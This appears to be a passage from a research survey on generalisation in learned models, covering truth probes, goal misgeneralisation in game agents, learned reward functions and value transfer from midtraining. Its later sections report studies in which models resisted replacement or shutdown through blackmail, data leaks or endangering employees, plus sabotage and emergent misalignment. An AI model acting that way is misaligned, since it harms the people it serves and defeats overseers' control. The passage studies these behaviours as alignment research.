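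The evidence suggests that answers agreeing with the user involve a separate concept that later training strengthened. Probes trained on four kinds of ordinary truth scored 0.74 on these answers in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version trained as a chatbot. However, the test counts a changed answer as a lie whenever the model first gave a different one. If a user who claims a doctorate in mathematics has persuaded the model, its activations may mark the new answer as true, and a sound truth probe should not flag it. Asking the question again later, without the user's opinion, would show only the model's usual answer. Asking again in the same conversation, after the user withdraws the claim to expertise, might better show whether the model was persuaded.

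### Does the model use the direction?

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change. This test is needed because a probe could transfer to every task even if the model didn't use that information.

Marks and Tegmark did this with directions learned in one task and applied in another. They gave the model statements about Spanish words, followed by "This statement is:". While it processed a false statement, they added just enough of the direction to turn the average false statement into the average true one by the probe's own measure. They also subtracted it from true statements. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

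(D after adding − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treats false statements exactly like true ones. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Direction learned from | Method | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
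| Cities, with negations | fitted weights | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" only | difference of averages | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first row is strong evidence that a direction learned from cities can control answers about vocabulary. *MURANO* (2026), which describes software for repeating such experiments, obtained 0.88 and 0.98 for the same case. The second row shows that a probe can detect truth about as accurately but have much less effect on the answers. Adding "smaller than" to the training data made the probe more accurate but weakened its effect. The last row is a reason for caution about the method, because a direction for likely text moved the answers nearly as much as some truth directions, even though likelihood is generally a poor guide to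 truth. True statements about Spanish vocabulary are usually also the likely ones, so this task can't distinguish the two kinds of direction. Repeating the intervention on negated statements, where likely text is often false, would distinguish them.

Later studies also find that the best directions for reading and steering differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the best steering directions are closer to the plain difference of averages than the best reading directions are. Ying and colleagues used their directions to steer Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small and mostly changed the model's confidence, not its answers, but they suggest that a direction useful for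 monitoring many domains may be poor at making a model more truthful.

Jayabahu found the same split in the instructed Gemma model at layer 32. When he pushed along the direction learned from allies, the model told rivals the truth in 16% to 93% of the rounds where the bit was 1, depending on the strength of the push. The direction learned from both groups was far better for reading the truth, but pushing along it moved this figure only between 37% and 52%. However, he applied the same push in every round, so the effect may be a bias towards answering "1" that has nothing to do with truth.

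Swapping avoids that weakness, because the right result differs from case to case. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests a direction for birth year by transplanting it from one person to another. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activations for the first person are

h₁ + (v · h₂ − v · h₁)v,

which gives the first person the second person's value along v and leaves everything else alone. If the model uses v for birth year, its estimate of the first person's decade of birth should move to the second person's. For truth, one could swap the value between a true and a false statement and check that each answer follows the statement it came from, in tasks that played no part in finding v.

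A direction found on one task can keep part of its effect on another. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) used prompts that contradict what a model has learned about the colours or materials of things. Directions found with one kind of prompt still affected answers to the other kind, but directions found on the task itself had substantially larger effects.

Of the interventions, removing a direction is the least conclusive when it has no effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) removed a probe's truth direction from the language model Minerva-7B, and the model produced the suppressed true answer in none of 25 cases. Removing a direction tied to the false answer restored the true one in 11. The probe's accuracy peaked at 0.77 about a third of the way through the network but was only about 0.61 across the later layers the study measured, so it may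 have tracked truth poorly there. Jayabahu removed a truth direction and saw no change in behaviour, but a new probe could still read the truth bit perfectly from what remained. As with the "dax" images, an incomplete removal cannot show that a model doesn't need the information.

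## Learned goals and rewards in new environments

An agent that learns from reward takes a series of actions, and the environment's dynamics determine which state follows each action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total as large as possible. A reward t steps away usually adds only γ^t times its value to the total, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1.

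Engineers can reuse a trained agent in a new environment, which may show what goal it pursues. They can also reuse a reward function to train another agent. Many reward functions are themselves learned, for instance from people's comparisons of two attempts at a task. An agent trained with a correct reward function can still pursue the wrong goal, and good behavior from an agent doesn't guarantee that the learned reward function it trained with is correct.

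### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the monsters but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The reward function was correct throughout, but in the training levels going right earned as much as getting the coin.

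The share of coins an agent collects is a misleading measure of its goal, because the coin often lies in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A program that chose at random between running and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards. They also observed it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

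A goal of reaching the end wall would also explain the basic result. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Their agents also had a critic, a component that learns to estimate future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and its estimates barely changed when the coin was removed. So the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, when the intended goal was to get the coin.

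In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training fits either choice, as it did with the green cube after training on red cubes and green balls, so the result shows a preference for colour over shape, not a mistake. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

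### How rare the revealing levels can be

More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be, the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

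In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how much variety is enough. They compared a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. For goals, distinguishing levels are the counterpart of distinguishing tasks.

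Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let the return on each level (its discounted total reward) lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy can be perfect on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, this policy meets the stopping criterion despite pursuing the wrong goal. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return.

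The remedy they study uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. An adversary that keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret will keep moving the cheese until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. In the basic version of the theory, the policy observes the whole level and could in principle get the best possible return on every level. A policy whose regret is at most ε on every level is therefore within ε of the best return on any mix of levels.

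Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels (α) between 0.001% and 10%. Standard training, which draws levels at random, produced the wrong goal in the cheese-in-a-corner world and the keys-and-chests world until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third world, where the mouse could confuse the cheese with a dish, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods produced the right goal in the corner world at 1%, and some did so with less.

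The strongest method also made small changes to levels that had produced high regret. It learned the right goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible return on each level. When the method had to estimate that return from the highest score so far, it did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests world. Its regret estimates were unreliable there because high scores rarely happen by chance when there are few chests. The edits also could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. A variant whose edits could do this sometimes learned the right goal even when the training data had no distinguishing levels. All of these results depend on the reward function being correct in the rare levels, where its designers may have paid the least attention.

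Testers face the same difficulty. If 1% of levels are distinguishing levels, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time, and a tester could mistake a single failure among 100 for an isolated error. Searching for levels with high regret would be more efficient, provided the tester can calculate the true reward.

Armstrong and colleagues took a different approach to the coin problem. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared the original levels with images from 50 new levels, without any new rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded getting the coin and the other rewarded reaching the end of the level. A person only had to look at an example of each and choose one. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got 71.70% of the coins and turned back for coins it had passed.

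### Goals in words

An agent that follows instructions gets its goal in words, so a tester can give it a new goal without changing its environment. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) ran an early experiment of this kind in a simulated 3D room, in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*. Their agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. It then succeeded almost every time it was asked to lift one of the others. In a harder version, it learned to lift all the objects but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray, and it then placed the others correctly over 90% of the time. Hill and colleagues note that lifting in this simulation does not depend on an object's shape, which makes the verb easier to transfer than it would be with a real hand.

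The agent did worse with less variety. After practising the putting task with only three objects, it succeeded on 63% of requests involving seven others. In a flat grid world seen from above, the success rate was 40%, compared with 60% when the view moved with the agent.

Negation was harder still. The agent learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. After training on the negation of 6 words, it followed only 40% of negated instructions with new words. This rose to 60% after training on 40 words and 78% after training on 100. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on 6 words had learned "not a box" as a list of the other five objects. Such lists would work for every training instruction but wouldn't help with an object that is on none of them.

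### Rewards that are right for the wrong reason

In the simplest environment in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), a goal block appeared in one of two corners of a small grid, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each step. Its predictions closely matched the true reward, but it had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible, which normally happens only when the agent is covering the goal. It had not learned to check whether the agent was on the goal.

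To confirm this, they made images that could not occur in the original environment. With the goal erased, the network gave a reward of about 1 although the agent had reached nothing. With goals in both corners, it gave about 0 when the agent reached one of them, because the other was still visible.

Yet agents trained with this faulty reward function in the two-goal environment did almost exactly as well as agents trained with the true one. The learned function gave slightly negative rewards for steps that did not end on a goal, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Testing the agents' behaviour therefore did not reveal the error, though testing the rewards directly would have. Michaud and colleagues describe an environment where behaviour would reveal it. If touching an object erased all the goals, the learned function would train the agent to head for that object.

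Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the score on the screen changes at the moment the player earns a reward. The learned reward function relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, where the display changes one step too late to be useful, the function relied on the ball. They then trained agents with and without the display. The table gives the agents' returns under the true reward.

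| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |

Hiding the score made the outputs of the Seaquest reward function much noisier, but agents trained with it did no worse than before relative to agents trained on the true reward. Returns also fell in Breakout, where the function's outputs had not changed. The returns alone would not have shown which of the two functions had used the score.

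### Training a new agent from an old reward

A reward function is usually trained alongside an agent. The agent acts, a person or program compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, the reward function is trained on these comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated function. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this agent the sampler. The sampler's good behaviour does not prove that the reward function is good, because the two developed together. They therefore applied frozen reuse to the reward function instead of a concept, keeping the finished function fixed while using it to train a new agent, the relearner, from random weights.

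Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to run. A program made 2,000 comparisons based on the true reward, which ruled out human error. The researchers varied the sampler's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of practice, they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each. More practice produced better samplers but worse relearners.

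This is probably because a well-practised sampler mostly provides clips of good running, so the reward function learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and more practice did not have the same effect in a small grid world.

Another grid world, with two rooms joined by a doorway, shows more clearly what can go wrong. The agent earned rewards for staying in the inner room. Samplers spent most of their time there, so the reward function was trained on little data from the outer room and sometimes gave high rewards for parts of it. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged the outputs of five reward networks, every relearner in 20 runs did at least as well as its sampler. The averaging hardly changed the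 samplers' performance, so evaluating only the samplers would not have shown its benefit.

Success on a new task can also be partial. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested a reward function that an automated search had built from generic events. On a task held out of the search, agents using this function succeeded in 4 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 for each of three generic alternatives. With another reward function, which was given the events that mattered, agents succeeded in all 20 runs. Something useful carried over from the search, but the evidence comes from a single new task.

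### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models train reward models to score answers, usually using comparisons between pairs of answers. They use the scores to pick the best of several answers or as the reward for further training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly on questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. The top models on the previous version scored at least 20 points lower on this one. Part of the drop comes from the format, since the reward model now has to find the one good answer among four instead of two, so guessing is right 25% of the time rather than 50%.

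Scores on the new benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model picked the best of several answers, but they predicted less reliably how well it would work for training another model. The reward model with the highest score was not always the best one to train with, because results could be much worse when the reward model and the model in training came from different lineages.

A poor result in training does not prove that the reward model has the wrong concept of a good answer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Accuracy depends only on whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, but training also requires clear differences between the scores of answers that the language model is likely to give. If V is the average variance of those scores at the start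 of training, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

The variance depends on the language model as well as on the reward model. A reward model might give bad answers very low scores and all decent answers nearly the same high score, though in the right order. It could quickly improve a weak model that produces both kinds, but a model that already gives only decent answers would learn almost nothing from it. Razin and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the best reward model can differ from one language model to another, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support this. This may explain some of the trouble with lineages, although Malik and colleagues did not test it.

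A tester should measure the spread of the reward model's scores on the new model's own answers before attributing a failed relearning test to the reward model. If the true reward is available, training a second copy of the new model on that reward would show whether it can learn the task at all.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some differences between reward functions never affect what a fully trained agent does. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a fixed number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by adding

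γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted additions come to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1,

because every state in between contributes the same amount once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, γ^T shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s_0) remains. (If the task can end, Φ has to be 0 in the final state.) The agent's return therefore changes by an amount that depends only on where it starts, which it cannot influence. The best policy stays the best, and since the calculation does not mention the dynamics, this holds in every environment. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999.

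For example, let Φ be 10 beside a window and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. A robot gets an extra 9 for walking to the window, loses 1 for each step it stays there, and loses 10 when it leaves. If it leaves at once, the discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays forever, the total is 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. These extra rewards would not affect the robot's behaviour in any building, although someone reading the reward function might think that it rewards the robot for visiting windows.

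The proof applies only to an agent that has finished learning, since such additions can speed up or slow down learning. The new agent must also use the same discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, staying at the window forever would be worth 9 − (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 8, and the robot might well go there.

In a single environment, far more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the full set for agents that receive a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their choices varied. If such an agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to s′, the reward function can be

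f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum is over all next states and v can be any function of the state. A grid with 100 squares and four actions has 400 rewards to determine. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 free.

### What several environments reveal

Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment usually removes this freedom. If two agents have the same reward function but sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies determine that function up to a constant. This is consistent with the result that no change of dynamics can reveal Φ, because Cao and colleagues attach each reward to a state and an action, not to the state that follows. Suppose the robot's reward function gives an extra 9 for walking east from the desk because the window is there. In a building with a wall to the east, it would still give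 the extra 9, and the robot's behaviour would change. If the extra reward were for arriving at the window, it would cancel out as before.

In practice, the two environments also have to differ enough. If they are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the agents' behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives similar conditions for two and three agents.

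*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies agents that always take the best action, with rewards that depend only on the state. Their behaviour shows which option they prefer but not how strongly, so it stays the same if all the rewards are multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to them. Amin and Singh compare this to measuring in dollars or cents. The right experiments remove other ambiguities. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It might value only x, or also square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls so that y is 4 steps away and x is 11 shows that the agent prefers y in that case. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no other rewards, y must then be worth at least 0.8^7, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

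An experimenter who could create any dynamics would need few environments. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between many pairs of states at a time to find the best and worst states. They then have it choose between each remaining state and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

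Choosing mazes carefully still helped a lot when only their walls could change. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Amin and Singh measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With a single maze, it stayed above 5 even for the best of many combinations of maze and method. After 25 mazes, it was 0.97 if the mazes were random and 0.27 if each was chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible. Of these two errors, only 0.97 is large enough to make a square worth 1 look worthless.

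Langosco and colleagues compare the coin problem to this kind of ambiguity, since levels with the coin at the end do not distinguish the two goals. But the theorems assume that an agent acts optimally for one fixed reward function, and a trained network may not. Cao and colleagues allow for this by showing that the reward function is either determined up to a constant or does not exist. If no single reward function fits an agent's behaviour in two environments, the agent either is not acting optimally or does not have the same goal in both.

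## Whether a value learned in one domain carries over to others

A value here means a standard that guides a model's choices, such as honesty or thrift. Chatbot developers mostly teach values by example. They fine-tune a model on conversations in which it behaves as they want, and hope it will behave equally well in situations the conversations don't cover.

To test whether a value carries over, researchers train a language model on choices that express the value in a narrow domain. Then, without further training, they have the model choose between options in other domains and check which value its choices express. As with the goals of game-playing agents, the new choices are informative only where rival values favour different options.

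Several of these experiments grew out of a result by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes, and the model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance claiming that AI should enslave humans. According to Nature Asia, it gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model never did. Betley's earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the effect did not appear when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security. So the model's behaviour elsewhere depended on the motive the examples implied as well as the code.

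### One taste in cheese, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different sets of computer-written documents. Each set discussed a model spec, a text that describes how developers want a model to behave. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on those preferences. They call the method model spec midtraining because the documents come after the general text that a model first learns from and before fine-tuning.

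The table shows what different motives for the cheese preferences would favour in other choices. The last three choices are invented.

| Choice | Likes affordable things | Likes American things | Only has tastes in cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese or Brie | cream cheese | cream cheese | cream cheese |
| Cheap print or costly painting | print | no preference | no preference |
| For or against "buy American" | no preference | for | no preference |
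| Cheap imported car or costly American one | imported | American | no preference |

The cheese examples fit all three columns, just as green emeralds fit both "green" and "grue", so more of them would not have distinguished the columns. The columns differ in the other rows. In tests on art, transport and fashion, the copy given documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items. In tests on economic and cultural opinions, the copy given documents about America took more pro-American positions. Both copies had the same fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from the documents.

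But the documents might have had this effect without the cheese. A model that reads a lot about affordability may come to favour cheap things whatever happens next. Li and colleagues checked this with models that had read the documents but had no cheese training, and these showed the values less strongly in the new domains. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked for stricter evidence, namely that the documents and the cheese together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Let T(d, c) be a model's score for a value, where d is 1 if it read the documents and c is 1 if it had the cheese training. The extra effect is

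T(1, 1) − T(0, 1) − T(1, 0) + T(0, 0).

For example, suppose the score is 0.40 with neither, 0.50 with the documents alone, 0.45 with the cheese alone and 0.70 with both. The extra effect is then 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.15. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and got these results:

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | +0.16 |
| Gemma | +0.12 | +0.04 |
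| OLMo | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Granite | +0.08 | +0.06 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly above zero, Gemma's for America is borderline, and the other five could be chance. Llama, the model family Li and colleagues used, showed the extra effect for America but not for affordability. OLMo's +0.09 for America means only that the cheese training reduced pro-American answers by less in the model that had read the documents than in the one that had not. OLMo was more pro-American after the documents alone than after both the documents and the cheese training. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged four runs. Their repeat still makes it doubtful that the cheese result holds for small models in general.

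The original test could distinguish a preference for affordable things from a preference for American things, and both from only a taste in cheese. It is less clear whether the test could rule out a preference for plain things over fancy ones, because cream cheese is plainer than Brie and cheap clothes are often plainer than expensive ones. A choice between a plain, expensive coat and a showy, cheap one would separate a preference for affordability from a preference for plainness.

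### When a few examples take sides

Baines and colleagues also ran a larger experiment of the same kind, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. A fictional charter sets rules for choosing among the qualified crews, such as favouring whichever has had the fewest voyages that year. None of the rules involves price. The rival motive is profit, which means picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (word fragments) about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 assignments in which the two motives led to the same crew.

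In new cases where the two motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This conflict makes the test stronger than the cheese one.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2%, with cases in which the motives conflicted and the correct answer went against what the model had read. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that values from midtraining are brittle. But in the charter model's training data, always following the charter would have given the wrong answer on those 164 examples, while always choosing the cheapest crew would have given the right answer on every example. Only the conflicting cases gave any evidence about which motive was correct, as with the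 2% of CoinRun levels where the coin was placed randomly. The result is still a practical concern, because a developer's data will usually contain some examples that favor the wrong value.

Both charter models, with and without the conflicting examples, could recall the charter's clauses and stated a preference for rules over profit about equally often, so a conversation with the model would not have revealed the change. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a research update from June 2026, reports that after early attempts at midtraining, Gemini 3 Flash could list the traits its makers wanted but did not reliably show them in conversation.

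Another experiment tested whether a model had learned the whole charter or only the parts it had practised. The documents covered seven clauses, but the training assignments, which now all followed the charter, used only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had read unrelated documents. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading about the charter made both models more likely to follow the unpractised clauses, but neither did so consistently.

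The training method also affected how well Gemma-4-26B picked up the charter motive from ambiguous examples. When the model learned by imitating correct answers, it gained 34 percentage points over a version that had not read about the charter. With reinforcement learning on the same assignments, and no reasoning before answering, the gain was only 8 points. When reinforcement learning did include reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

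### Agents that learn they may be replaced

Li and colleagues applied their method to a more serious problem. In an existing set of tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on documents about this spec and then on short conversations that reflected it. None of these conversations involved using tools or acting on a company's behalf.

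| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and conversations | 5% | 7% |

The table gives the share of tests in which the model took a harmful action. The documents helped Qwen2.5 a lot. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the conversations. When Baines and colleagues retested the published models, they found harmful actions in 14% of tests with the conversations alone and 11% with the documents as well. Li and colleagues also report that the benefit of the documents can disappear when there are many conversations and they include reasoning.

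The value here had to carry over from talk to action, a substantial change of role, but both the spec and the tests were about self-preservation. We would expect a low score from a model that cares about the people involved, but also from one that has merely stopped caring about its own survival, or one that avoids any drastic step. To distinguish these, a tester could give the agent a chance to prevent harm to an employee by taking an unusual but permitted step, such as phoning the emergency services. A passive agent would fail this test. Another test could offer the agent a harmful way to reach a goal unrelated to its survival.

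The behaviour was also sensitive to conflicting examples. In the repeat by Baines and colleagues, replacing 2% of the good conversations with bad ones raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. Replacing 20% returned it to 67%, the rate before this training. The documents still gave some protection, since a model not trained on them had a rate of 65% with 2% bad conversations.

It is uncertain whether values learned from documents survive the long training in reasoning that developers now give their models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behaved well, another on the same number in which they behaved badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and similar problems. The first version did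 best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the first two scored about the same on more realistic conversations, and none of the three was clearly best in agent tasks. Unlike Li and colleagues, OpenAI did not follow the documents with examples of good behaviour, so its models had no such examples to interpret in light of the documents.

### Training near the test, or on reasons

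A model may also do well because its training closely resembled the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem after finding that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tried different kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of harmful actions across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

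| Added training | Amount (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with harmless actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, the model trained on about 10,000 examples of resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests, and it still gave in 15% of the time. Training on answers that discussed the ethics of the situation worked far better. In the last row, the training was much less like the tests, because the person asking for advice faced the dilemma and the model had nothing to gain. It was still as effective as the answers that discussed ethics, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

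These tests can't show whether a model trained on similar scenarios learned a general value or only how to behave in those scenarios. To find out, Kutasov and colleagues used an automated assessment that covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment, and the model trained on advice did best. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

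Kutasov and colleagues attribute the success of the advice data to the reasons it contains, but their comparison doesn't isolate the reasons. The larger set of test-like scenarios also contained ethical reasoning and still did not help on the wider assessment, so the change of domain may have mattered more there. A comparison within the advice data gives better evidence about the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of the values the company wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely better than with no added training. But the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it.

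In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in contrast to OpenAI's result, but that later training was itself meant to make the model harmless.

Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that the original Claude 4 models had learned their values too narrowly. Almost all of the models' training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats without tools. A model that had learned only to refuse harm in chats would have fit this training as well as one that had learned to avoid harm in general. When the researchers added tool descriptions to the same chats, scores on the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in the chats. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt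 gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of what it had learned was how Claude behaves.

A value can also spread too far. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible, but nearly all of them involved unclear requests, and the model began asking for clarification even when asked what 1 + 1 is. It had learned "always ask", which fits the examples as well as "ask when the request is unclear". A test for a value therefore needs cases where the value does not apply, just as the pigeon experiments needed photographs without trees.

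### Four ethical outlooks

Del Pinal and colleagues compared how far different ethical outlooks carry over. They started with a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They wrote four constitutions. The consequentialist one is based on the results of actions, the deontological one on universal duties, and the virtue-based one on traits such as honesty and courage. The fourth, "subordinate", requires the model to defer to human authority. For each constitution, a larger model criticised and revised the helpful model's answers to harmful requests, and the revised answers became training data.

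Each model trained on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful ones. The harmful requests came from many categories in the broad version. In the narrow versions, they all concerned either harassment or illegal acts, and the researchers removed any that also belonged to a category they wanted to test.

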